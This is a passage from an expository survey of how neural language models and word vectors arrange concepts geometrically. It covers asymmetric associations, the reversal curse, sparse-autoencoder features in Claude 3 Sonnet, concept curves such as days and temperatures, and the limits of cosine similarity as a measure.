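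This experiment is the best support for treating the map as a model in the strict sense. The map correctly predicts distances between items that never appeared together in the network's training data, whereas a memory with random keys predicts no relation between them. However, the experiment covers only words that share many neighbouring words, so it doesn't show whether networks also arrange arbitrary facts in space.

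The proofs cover only word vectors. Large language models show similar shapes, but so far this has been observed rather than proved. In these models, unlike in fixed word vectors, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics from shifts in time or space to other symmetries, so that the symmetry of a set of words determines the form of its layout.

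### Distances that ought to be the same both ways

On any map, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the detour through B (the triangle inequality).

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human judgments of similarity break the rules of distance. In his best-known example, most people considered North Korea very similar to China but China much less similar to North Korea. He proposed that people count the features two things share and subtract the features they don't, giving more weight to the unshared features of the subject of the comparison. If someone knows five features of North Korea and ten of China, three of them shared, and each unshared feature counts 0.5 for the subject and 0.1 for the other country, then North Korea's similarity to China is 3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3, and China's similarity to North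 Korea is 3 − 3.5 − 0.2 = −0.7. A single distance cannot represent both values because it is the same in both directions.

Word associations show the same pattern on a larger scale. Nelson and colleagues had 6,000 people read cue words and write down the first word that came to mind. Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007) used these data to compare how likely each word in a pair was to prompt the other. In more than 85% of pairs, one direction was at least ten times as likely as the other. They also found triples that break the triangle rule. For example, "asteroid" is closely related to "belt" and "belt" to "buckle", but "asteroid" is unrelated to "buckle".

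Cosine similarity has its own version of the triangle rule, because the angle between two vectors can't exceed the sum of their angles with a third. If "asteroid" and "belt" have a cosine of 0.9, and so do "belt" and "buckle", each angle is about 26 degrees, and "asteroid" and "buckle" must have a cosine of at least 0.62. The rule weakens quickly as the cosines fall. With two cosines of 0.7, the third can be as low as −0.02, so the objection is serious only for words that are very close on the map.

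Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, tested word2vec and GloVe, a related method that fits co-occurrence counts directly, against the same human data. Since cosines cannot differ by direction, they also gave the vectors a better chance by computing a probability,

$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{e^{a \cdot b}}{Z(a)},$$

where Z(a) adds up $e^{a \cdot x}$ over all words x. For comparison they included a topic model, which doesn't place words in a space. It describes each topic as a set of word probabilities, so "belt" can belong to both astronomy and clothing without bringing the two together.

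| Model and training text | Median rank of people's commonest answer, out of 3,951 | Correlation with human asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec (skip-gram), 3.9 billion words | 21 | 0.19 |
| Word2vec (CBOW variant), 100 billion words | 13 | 0.20 |
| GloVe, 6 billion words | 11 | 0.48 |
| Topic model, 8 million words | 23 | 0.49 |

The vectors are good at identifying which words are related. The answer people gave most often was typically among GloVe's first dozen candidates. The vectors are worse at capturing the direction of an association. On that measure, a topic model trained on 8 million words matched the best vectors, which were trained on 6 billion. The vectors also failed the triangle test, even with probabilities instead of cosines. When two links in a triple were strong, the third was never close to zero, whereas in the human data it often is. The topic model and plain co-occurrence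 counts reproduced the human pattern. Nematzadeh and colleagues could not tune their own GloVe models because of a programming error, so a better-tuned version might score higher.

The probability formula allows only a limited kind of asymmetry. Its numerator is the same in both directions, so the ratio of p(b | a) to p(a | b) is Z(b)/Z(a), and all asymmetry comes from Z, a single number per word that reflects a kind of popularity. The model can represent the tendency of rare words to call up common ones. But if "a" calls up "b" more strongly than the reverse, and likewise for "b" and "c", the same must hold for "a" and "c". GloVe's correlation of 0.48 suggests that a good part of human asymmetry may be of this kind.

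Data on people's associations can't settle what a network has learned, because the network may not share them. In a language model, "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle" also don't form a triangle, because the model computes different activations for "belt" in "asteroid belt" and in "belt buckle", which gives the word two points instead of one.

This answer does not work for every triangle. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) found that people also break both rules when they compare relations between words. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) gives an example of a broken triangle in which none of the words is ambiguous. Nurse is to patient as mother is to baby, and mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole, but hardly anyone would accept that nurse is to patient as frog is to tadpole. The first two pairs are alike because one party looks after the other, and the last two because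 one is the other's parent.

### When "A is B" does not give "B is A"

A more direct test is to train a network to give B when shown A, then ask it for A when shown B. If the network stored the link as nearness, bringing A closer to B would also bring B closer to A, so the training should make both tasks easier.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities and gave each a unique description. "Daphne Barrington", for instance, was the director of "A Journey Through Time". In one group of facts the name always came before the description, and in another the description always came first. Each group contained 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways. A third group presented other facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements are reversible. The researchers fine-tuned the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on these texts, then asked it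 questions in new wordings.

| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a question reversed a trained fact, giving the description and asking for the name, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and Meta's Llama-1 showed the same failure, and a larger dataset did not help. Yet models can easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the failure concerns what the weights store during training.

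Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in real knowledge. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time. This produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. When given the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. For example, it can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but can't name him as her son. This result is less certain than the first because nobody outside OpenAI knows which orders of the names appeared in GPT-4's training data, and its later training may have made it less likely to give information about private people. But Llama-1 models, which had no such later training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

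A failed reversal counts as an error only if the reversed statement follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that the slogan "A is B, so B is A" can mislead. A model would be wrong to infer "A city is Paris" from "Paris is a city". Berglund's invented descriptions avoid this problem because each fits only one person.

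Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the effect persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which most items appear very rarely, so many facts may never appear in both orders. Training models on both ordinary text and the same text in reverse, with names kept intact, improved their performance on reversed questions.

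*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already attributed the reversal curse partly to the training objective, and work from 2026 supports this. In controlled experiments with synthetic facts, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models failed because of the left-to-right order of training, not because they couldn't handle inverse relations. When the data contained both orders, accuracy was nearly equal in the two directions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the block of a weight matrix needed to answer the reverse question stays at zero when training runs in only one direction. The right answer then scores no higher than any wrong one, as Berglund and colleagues observed.

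Other training objectives do better than next-token prediction at recalling associations in reverse. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared next-token prediction with two methods that hide words and train the model to restore them. The first used BERT-style models, which see the text on both sides of a gap. The second used ordinary left-to-right models, which read a copy of the sentence with gaps before predicting the complete version. In reverse tests on invented celebrities, next-token prediction scored close to 0%, the first method 86% and the second 45%. Both methods fell to 0% if training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, so the models had to practise predicting that name from the rest of the sentence.

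A model that can reverse a fact might still represent both directions as one shared point, which would fit the map metaphor. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activations for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart. They also looked for a standard step leading from any fact to its reverse, like the step from man to woman. In the left-to-right model, a linear classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. In the BERT-style model, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same subject. Both results suggest that the models store the two directions separately. The evidence is limited, since the distances come from 20 facts, the largest model had only 4 billion weights, and a linear test could have missed a more complicated mapping between the two directions. The two analyses also give conflicting results about which training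 method groups facts more strongly by subject.

According to *DiffER* (2026), the usual explanation is that feed-forward layers act as one-way memories, in which a value does not retrieve its key. The lookup view predicts this. *DiffER* adds that the explanation is based almost entirely on left-to-right models, so the one-way links may come from how those models learn rather than from a property of all neural networks.

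### Two vectors for each word

A defender of the map can reply that a network need not give each word a single point. Word2vec has two vectors per word, so the score from "France" to "Paris" uses one pair of vectors and the score from "Paris" to "France" uses another. Nematzadeh and colleagues used only one vector per word in their formula, so they did not test this possibility. More generally, a network can multiply the first vector, x, by a matrix A before comparing it with the second, y. The score $y^\top A x$ usually changes when x and y are swapped. *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?* (2020) offers some evidence that direction matters in trained networks. It reports that a directed measure of association in BERT followed human data, while cosine similarity did not.

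Two vectors per word allow associations to be asymmetric, but training must also treat the two directions differently. A word2vec window that extends equally far to the left and right counts "France" beside "Paris" as often as "Paris" beside "France". The PMI table is therefore symmetric, and at the optimum that Levy and Goldberg derived, the two scores are equal despite the separate vectors. Next-token prediction distinguishes the directions, because "The capital of France is Paris" trains the model to produce "Paris" after "France" and not the other way round. Gemma 2 can learn this difference even though it uses one table for input and output tokens, because 26 layers of computation lie between the two uses.

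The reply keeps the vectors but makes them less like a map, because two words no longer need to have a single distance between them. "France" as an input may be close to "Paris" as an output, while "Paris" as an input is perpendicular to "France" as an output. With enough dimensions, two sets of vectors can also reproduce any table of associations, just as 19 dimensions can accommodate any ranking of 20 items. The claim that associations are distances between inputs and outputs therefore excludes some possible tables only if there are few dimensions compared with items, so that words have to share structure, as the months do with "ski" and "beach".

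Distances between one input and another are easier to defend. They measure how similarly the network treats two words. This similarity is symmetric, so if a network treats "France" much as it treats "Japan", it treats "Japan" much as it treats "France". The reversal curse does not count against such a map, because it concerns the link from an input to an output. The nurse, the mother and the frog are still a problem, because one overall distance has to combine looking after someone with being their parent. The space can keep the two separate only if it gives each its own direction.

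## Concepts as directions and curves

If caring has one direction in activation space and parenthood has another, the activation for "mother" can point partly along both. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts this way in general. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the hypothesis to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the company Anthropic released in March 2024. They call a concept that the network represents a feature, and they treat an activation x as a weighted sum of feature directions:

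$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature i, $f_i$ is the strength of feature i on the current input, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero on any one input.

In one experiment, a model had to continue the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The two features that contributed most to its preference for "sad" over "happy" were one that responds to a wish to be alone and one that responds to expressions of sadness. When concepts are directions that can be added together, ten directions are enough to represent every combination of ten concepts, each present or absent, whereas a map with a separate region for each combination would need 1,024 regions.

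### Six features in two dimensions

A high-dimensional space has room for superposition, in which features outnumber dimensions and their directions overlap. The drawback of this overlap is easiest to see in two dimensions.

Suppose a network has to represent six features in two dimensions. It can give them six directions of length 1, spaced 60 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later layer could take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, double it, subtract 1, and replace any negative result with zero. If one feature is active alone at strength 1, its reading is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. The two neighbouring directions each have a cosine of 0.5 with the active one, so their readings are 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. The other three readings are also zero, because their results are negative before the last step. The network can represent all six features this way without error, but only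 if one feature is active at a time.

| Active features, each at strength 1 | Angle between them | What a later layer reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Feature 1 at strength 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 60° | Features 1 and 2, each at strength 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 120° | Feature 2 at strength 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 180° | Nothing |

Directions 1 and 3 add up to exactly direction 2, so when features 1 and 3 are both present, the network misses them and detects feature 2, which is absent. Opposite features cancel out. Neighbouring features interfere least, because the later layer still detects the right two and only overestimates their strength.

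This is why features that often occur together should end up with overlapping directions. Training lowers the average error, and frequent mistakes add more to that average than rare ones. If there is no room for a right angle between two features that often occur together, the error is lower when their directions are close than when they are 120 degrees apart. Features that never occur together can have any angle between them. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments on small networks by Elhage and colleagues, independent features were almost at right angles, and correlated ones overlapped so that they reinforced each other. The direction view therefore predicts, as the map does, that related concepts lie close together, at least when they are related by occurring together.

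In 2,304 dimensions, the width of the Gemma 2 model described earlier, the interference is milder. One unrelated feature at full strength typically disturbs the reading of another by 0.02. The disturbances from a hundred such features partly cancel, leaving a total of about $\sqrt{100/2304}$, or 0.2. With a thousand features the total rises to about 0.66, so superposition still needs most features to be inactive at any moment.

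### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Researchers see only the sums and have to work out the directions and the strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this for the first network's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained one on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

The procedure starts by running a large amount of text through the language model and recording the activation x for each token. An encoder then computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

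$$f_i = \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The rule for reading features in the plane (double the dot product, subtract 1, drop negatives) is an encoder of this kind. Next, a decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises each feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. It includes the length of each decoder vector because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the vectors long. Finally, someone looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and names the feature.

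The penalty on strength also determines how the autoencoder represents an activation. In the plane, features 1 and 3 together produce the same activation as feature 2 alone. The pair requires 2 units of strength and the single feature requires 1, so the autoencoder will use feature 2 even if the network combined features 1 and 3.

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active on a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

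An autoencoder returns directions whatever it is trained on, so finding them is no evidence that the network uses directions. Changing a feature and watching the output is a better test. When Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When they set a feature for errors in computer code to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without its bug. Results at such extreme values show that a direction can influence the output, but they are weaker evidence of how much it does so in ordinary use. The experiment with the prompt about John was closer to ordinary use, because the researchers only switched off features that were already active.

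### Neighbourhoods in the dictionary

Once every feature has a direction, researchers can measure how close features are to one another. Templeton and colleagues did this using the cosine between decoder vectors. These distances are between dictionary entries, not between the activations for two words or texts.

Features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, were near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and nearby Solano County were farther away. Those for tourist attractions in other parts of the world, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were farther still. Alcatraz often appears in the same texts as the bridge, so superposition would explain its position. The Isle of Skye seldom does, and its link to the bridge probably comes from appearing in similar contexts, as with "coffee"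 and "tea" in word vectors.

The neighbourhood around a feature for inner conflict had one area for balancing trade-offs and, next to it, another for opposing principles and legal conflict. Features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt were relatively far from both. A third neighbourhood, around immunology, had features for legal and social immunity grouped well apart from the medical ones, despite the shared word. The researchers chose these neighbourhoods and described them from two-dimensional plots, which can introduce patterns that aren't in the underlying data, as a later section explains.

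The neighbourhoods also change with the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary had a single feature for San Francisco. The middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven more specific ones, all close to the original direction. Templeton and colleagues call this feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also had features with no counterpart in smaller ones, such as a group about earthquakes. The number of San Francisco features therefore depends on the size of the dictionary and doesn't measure how many concepts of San Francisco the model has.

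Even the largest dictionary lacked features for some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. From this pattern, the researchers estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that lacks its own feature, because several features can identify it together. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State would be enough to identify New York City.

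### What a feature's name leaves out

Researchers name a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly, but it may respond to something else when it is weakly active. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features matched the feature's name. Strong activations matched well, and weaker ones matched less. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transport infrastructure, which responded strongly to bridges and tunnels, was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. If weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones, the name describes only a minority of the feature's activations.

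A weak activation could reflect low confidence, a looser relation to the concept, interference from overlapping directions, or a mistake by the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that setting small ones to zero makes the reconstruction only slightly worse. This is a reasonable defence of naming the feature for what it does at full strength, but it doesn't justify reading every activation as a reference to the bridge.

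A feature can also be inactive when its concept is present. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of preliminary results, describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched 160,000 short passages for the concepts behind the same four features. Passages about the bridge were too rare to test its feature. The other three features mostly failed to respond, even to passages rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for relevance. A text on the growth of nerve fibres did not activate the feature for brain sciences, and a text about Angkor Wat did not activate the one for monuments and tourist attractions. Another feature in the dictionary, which responded to the history of tourist attractions, was active on every highly rated passage about them. No such feature was found for brain sciences, where several features each covered part of the topic.

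These results weaken the idea that concepts and directions correspond one to one. Several features can together cover a single concept, which raises the question of how such groups are arranged.

### Crystals and lobes

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for such arrangements at several scales in the smallest Gemma 2 model. At the smallest scale, they searched for "crystals", sets of four points that form a parallelogram, as "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" ideally do. They also accepted trapezoids, in which the steps between two pairs of points are parallel but differ in length. For example, the steps from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern would both point in a "capital of" direction. They computed the difference between every pair of feature vectors and grouped similar differences, so that they could find crystals without deciding beforehand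 what to look for.

This search found mostly noise. The researchers then turned from the autoencoder's features to the model's own activations in an early layer, using word pairs with known relations. The parallelograms there were also poor, partly because word length accounted for the largest variation among the differences. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", which distorted the shape. After a projection removed such distractions, the pairs fell into clear groups.

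Linear discriminant analysis, the method behind that projection, uses each pair's relation as a label and looks for the projection that best separates the groups, so some improvement was to be expected. The result shows that activations can contain consistent steps hidden by larger, irrelevant differences, but it is weak evidence for crystals among the features themselves, where the direct search had failed.

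At a larger scale, Li and colleagues asked whether features that fire together also lie near each other. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, using a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12, and counted two features as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They grouped the features by co-occurrence alone, without using their directions, and called the groups "lobes", after the lobes of the brain. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

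Li and colleagues compared these functional groups with the geometry in two ways. First, they also grouped the features by cosine similarity and calculated how much information one grouping gives about the other. The result was 954 standard deviations above a baseline made by shuffling the labels of the cosine groups. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on features it had not seen. The result was 74 standard deviations above a baseline that replaced the feature directions with random ones.

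Numbers that large rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely function and position match. With 16,000 features, even a loose match would be many standard deviations from random. The baselines are also easy to beat, because they assume directions have nothing to do with what features represent. If features that occur together tend to overlap, as in the plane, one would expect coarse lobes. Li and colleagues leave open why the structure forms.

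### Days of the week on a circle

A direction suits a property that can be more or less present, such as sadness. It is less clear how a direction would represent the days of the week. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues in which the days formed a circle inside language models, much like the months in word vectors.

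If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. Moving forward one day is then a rotation, and no single vector can be added to every day to reach the next. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday, for example, point in almost opposite directions, about 154 degrees apart. The arrangement is regular, but these steps do not form a parallelogram like the one in the king and queen analogy.

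Chris Olah, who helped to formulate the direction view, argues in the notes from Anthropic that earlier statements of it mixed two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning that different features combine by addition and a feature becomes more intense by growing longer in the same direction. Olah considers the second claim more important and accepts that a feature may have several dimensions. The circle of days satisfies the second claim if the angle gives the day and the length gives the intensity.

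The same condition makes a straight line through the origin a bad way to represent years. If 1900 were one unit along the line and 1950 two units along it, a strongly active 1900 would be identical to a weakly active 1950. Different years therefore have to lie at different angles, as they can on a curve. Cowley and colleagues report that Modell and colleagues found such curves for successive years, winding through several dimensions although time has only one. The extra bends may help a later layer distinguish between years, because neighbouring points on a gentle arc lie in almost the same direction and bending the arc through further dimensions can separate them.

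Bhalla and colleagues collected activations from layer 19 of Meta's 8-billion-weight model Llama 3.1. The activations for days, ages, temperatures and colours formed smooth curves or surfaces. To test whether the model uses these shapes, the researchers gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the corresponding answers also changed gradually. This is causal evidence, which a plot of the activations could not provide.

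They then asked how a sparse autoencoder represents a curve. In the best case, called capture, a small fixed group of features describes the whole curve, as two axes describe a circle. In shattering, different features describe different stretches. Dilution is in between, with many overlapping features describing the curve together and no small group being enough. In a test with 48 artificial shapes of known form, autoencoders could capture the shapes, but only if the number of features allowed to be active at once was about right.

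The autoencoders trained on Llama 3.1 mostly diluted the curves. Adding features kept improving the reconstructions well beyond the number of dimensions that a curve occupies. Individual features resembled local detectors, and some responded to a single day of the week. Some year features responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

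On this account, splitting does not require the network to store ever finer concepts, because one can cut a curve into any number of pieces. This may explain features for years or temperatures, but it is less obviously right for San Francisco, because nobody has shown that the eleven features lie on a common curve.

The results are also evidence against using cosines to decide which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues took the three main features for each of colours, days and temperatures and tried five ways of sorting the nine into their groups. Sorting by the cosine between decoder vectors failed. Two measures based on which features fire together, or tend not to, worked best. Nine features make a small test, but the reason cosine failed is general. Features that share a curve may be perpendicular, like the two axes of a circle, or may cover distant parts of it. This is compatible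 with the lobes, which are groups of thousands of features, because mathematical features can broadly tend to lie on the same side of the space without the features for Monday and Thursday being close.

### Boiling water and 100 °C

The direction view suggests that a network relates boiling water to 100 °C because both activations contain a component for "very hot". Cowley and colleagues tested this explanation on gemma-2-2b-it, the chat version of the same Gemma 2 model.

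They first made one vector for each of 18 water words or phrases, such as "ice", "fog", "cool water" and "boiling water". Each vector is the average activation on texts that feature the concept minus the average on texts that don't. They did the same for temperatures from −20 to 110 °C. The water texts never gave a temperature in numbers, and the temperature texts never mentioned water, so the two sets of vectors could not become similar through shared sentences.

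The researchers next computed "moves", the differences between two vectors from the same set. The move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. Subtraction removes whatever the two concepts have in common, such as being water. The researchers then measured the cosine between every pair of water moves and between every corresponding pair of temperature moves, to see whether the similarities matched. For example, if the move from icy to boiling water is more like the one from cold to hot than the one from cool to warm, the move from 1 to 100 °C should also be more like the one from 8 to 55 °C than the one from 15 to 35 °C. With 49 moves in each set, there were 1,176 pairs to compare.

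The comparison used only the order of the similarities, as Shepard's maps did. The rank correlation at layer 10 was 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order in both sets. Cowley and colleagues calculated a baseline by randomly reassigning the temperatures to the water words. The baseline averaged 0.31, and a value as high as 0.62 occurred at most once in 5,000 attempts. The baseline is well above zero because two moves with a common endpoint are similar however the words and temperatures are paired, so the relevant figure is the gap between 0.62 and 0.31.

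The directions hardly agreed, with an average cosine of only 0.07 between a water move and its matching temperature move. Even within each set, moves towards warmer values had average cosines of only 0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius, so neither set has one dominant direction for "warmer". The two sets may still share a weak component, because 0.07 is more than three times the typical size of the cosine between random vectors in 2,304 dimensions.

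A sparse autoencoder would not have revealed the relation. The 20 strongest features for "boiling water" and the 20 strongest for 100 °C had none in common. When matching concepts did share a feature, it was a general one. For instance, the feature that "ice", "hail", "snow", "frost" and "sleet" each shared with their temperatures was for winter weather and clothing.

Cowley and colleagues found the same pattern for three common metaphors. In "argument is war", "attack" corresponds to "criticise" and "surrender" to "concede", although the vectors came from texts that used every word literally. The arrangements matched in Gemma. In two larger models, they matched at every depth tested for temperature and two of the metaphors. The result for "ideas are food" was less reliable. At layer 10 in Gemma, it stopped being significant when a single pair whose vectors did not work was removed. A comparison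 of roles in different professions, such as doctor and lawyer, succeeded for only two of ten pairs.

Many of the Celsius vectors behind the temperature result were poor representations by the researchers' own test. Adding a vector to the model's activations should make the model write about that temperature, but at layer 10 only 40% of the vectors scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. The result still held when the researchers removed the weakest 30% of the pairs. A more basic concern is that the random baseline shuffles the temperatures, which destroys their order as well as their pairing with the water words. Any two scales that a network represents in order might have similar arrangements, and the baseline doesn't rule this out. A comparison with an unrelated scale, such as people's ages, would show how much of the agreement is specific to temperature. This concern applies less to "argument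 is war", which is not a scale.

If the finding holds, a list of features and their strengths is an incomplete description of what a network has learned. The vectors for boiling water and 100 °C are still directions that can be added to an activation, so the representations are still linear in Olah's sense. But related concepts would not have to share a direction or lie close together. Suppose the water words lie on a curve in only the first two coordinates, and the temperatures lie on an identical curve in only the third and fourth. Every cosine between a water move and a temperature move is then zero, yet a single matrix can place the water curve exactly on the temperature curve by mapping the first two coordinates to the third and fourth.

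Cowley and colleagues suggest that networks keep related domains in matching arrangements because this makes such comparisons easy to compute. They also speculate that matching several other domains at once bends the curves more than their own content requires. Their measurements are correlations and do not show that the model ever compares water with temperatures. For evidence that a model uses curves to make comparisons, they cite Gurnee and colleagues' study of a counting task, in which attention aligns two separate curves before comparing them.

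## How measurement can create nearness and clusters

Most of the evidence for maps and directions consists of cosines between vectors, and researchers often plot the vectors in two dimensions. Sceptics object that both cosines and plots add structure of their own. A cosine can depend on a choice of scale that doesn't affect the model's predictions, and a plot can show clusters in random data. Even a real cluster may have no effect on what the network does.

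### Same predictions, different cosines

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple models of the kind used to recommend films. Such a model gives every user and every film a vector, and the dot product of the two predicts whether the user will choose the film. For example, if film A is (1, 1), film B is (1, −1) and a user is (6, 2), the user's score is 8 for A and 4 for B, and the cosine between the two films is 0. We can then multiply the first coordinate of every film by some factor and divide the first coordinate of every user by the same factor.

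| Factor | Film A | Film B | User | User's scores for A and B | Cosine between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (6, 2) | 8 and 4 | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (2, 2) | 8 and 4 | 0.8 |
| 1/3 | (1/3, 1) | (1/3, −1) | (18, 2) | 8 and 4 | −0.8 |

The factor cancels when the model multiplies a user's vector by a film's, so every prediction stays the same. It doesn't cancel in a comparison between two films, so their cosine can take almost any value between −1 and 1. All three versions of the model fit the viewing data equally well, so the data can't determine whether these two films are similar.

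Training commonly penalises large numbers to avoid fitting noise, and the form of the penalty determines whether training fixes the scaling. One common penalty applies to the product of the two sets of vectors. Rescaling leaves this product unchanged, so the penalty doesn't favour any scaling. Another penalty adds up the squares of the user coordinates and the film coordinates. Tripling a film coordinate multiplies its contribution to this penalty by nine, and only one scaling gives the lowest total. The cosines are then unique, although Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity.

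Under the first penalty, if the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted scaling gives the absurd result that every pair of different items has a cosine of 0, so each item resembles only itself. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five known groups. When they applied three reasonable scalings to the same trained model, the patterns of cosines between items were very different. Steck and colleagues compared these patterns by eye, which is enough to show that scaling matters but not to measure how much it matters in practice.

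Word2vec's definition has the same gap. The training objective that Levy and Goldberg analysed contains only dot products between word vectors and context vectors, and these stay the same if one stretches the word vectors along any axis and shrinks the context vectors to match. The co-occurrence table therefore determines how strongly "coffee" goes with "drink", but it doesn't by itself determine the cosine between "coffee" and "tea". In an actual training run, the starting values and the training method determine the scaling, so the cosines may be similar across runs and still depend partly on the method.

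Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but they did not test any. One case can be checked by hand in the feed-forward layers described earlier, where each key produces a coefficient and negative coefficients become zero. Tripling a key and dividing its value by three leaves the layer's output the same on every input, but it triples that coefficient, which changes the cosines between lists of coefficients. This doesn't show that activations between layers can be rescaled as freely, since many other parts of the network use them.

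### Vectors of length one

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the calculation but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. If training forces every film vector to have length 1, the free choice disappears, because stretching one axis would normally change those lengths. Dividing by the length after training does not remove the free choice, because the cosine already does that division and still gives the results in the table above.

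Bouhsine's proof misses a case. If we scale films A and B down to length 1, then multiply their first coordinates by 1.34 and their second by 0.45, both still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. This omission is harmless in most real collections. A third film at (1, 0) would end up with length 1.34, which breaks the unit-length condition. In a large and varied set of items, no such rescaling keeps every length at 1. Steck and colleagues had suggested training on cosines as one remedy, so the two sides disagree less than Bouhsine's title implies.

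Bouhsine's reply covers models trained by comparing normalised vectors. His examples are CLIP, which matches images with captions, and the sentence-transformers that people use to search documents. The reply doesn't cover recommendation models trained on plain dot products, and Bouhsine concedes that, in deep networks generally, training produces scalings that nobody chose. An ordinary language model is trained to predict the next token, which doesn't require the cosines between its middle-layer activations to be meaningful. Claims that "France" is near "Paris" at layer 12 usually concern these activations.

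### Common words and crowded directions

A word's frequency also affects the cosines between its activations. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as one about carrying camping gear and one about sound carrying over water. Experts had judged whether the word meant the same in both. The researchers computed the cosine between the word's two activations in BERT and counted the meanings as the same if it exceeded 0.8, the cut-off that worked best on the training examples. Among the most frequent tenth of the words, experts judged the meanings to be the same in 54% of pairs, but only 25% of pairs had a cosine above 0.8.

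Frequent words tend to have more senses, but frequency still affected how close words appeared when Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of senses. They attribute this to common words occupying more of the space. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences and calculated the smallest ball that contained all ten activations. The ball's radius rose with the logarithm of the word's frequency, with a correlation of 0.62. In a second dataset, a simple correction for frequency only raised the share of variation in human ratings that the model explained from 44.3% to 44.6%. A fair comparison therefore needs words of similar frequency. Otherwise, a rare pair may look closer than a common one for reasons unrelated to meaning.

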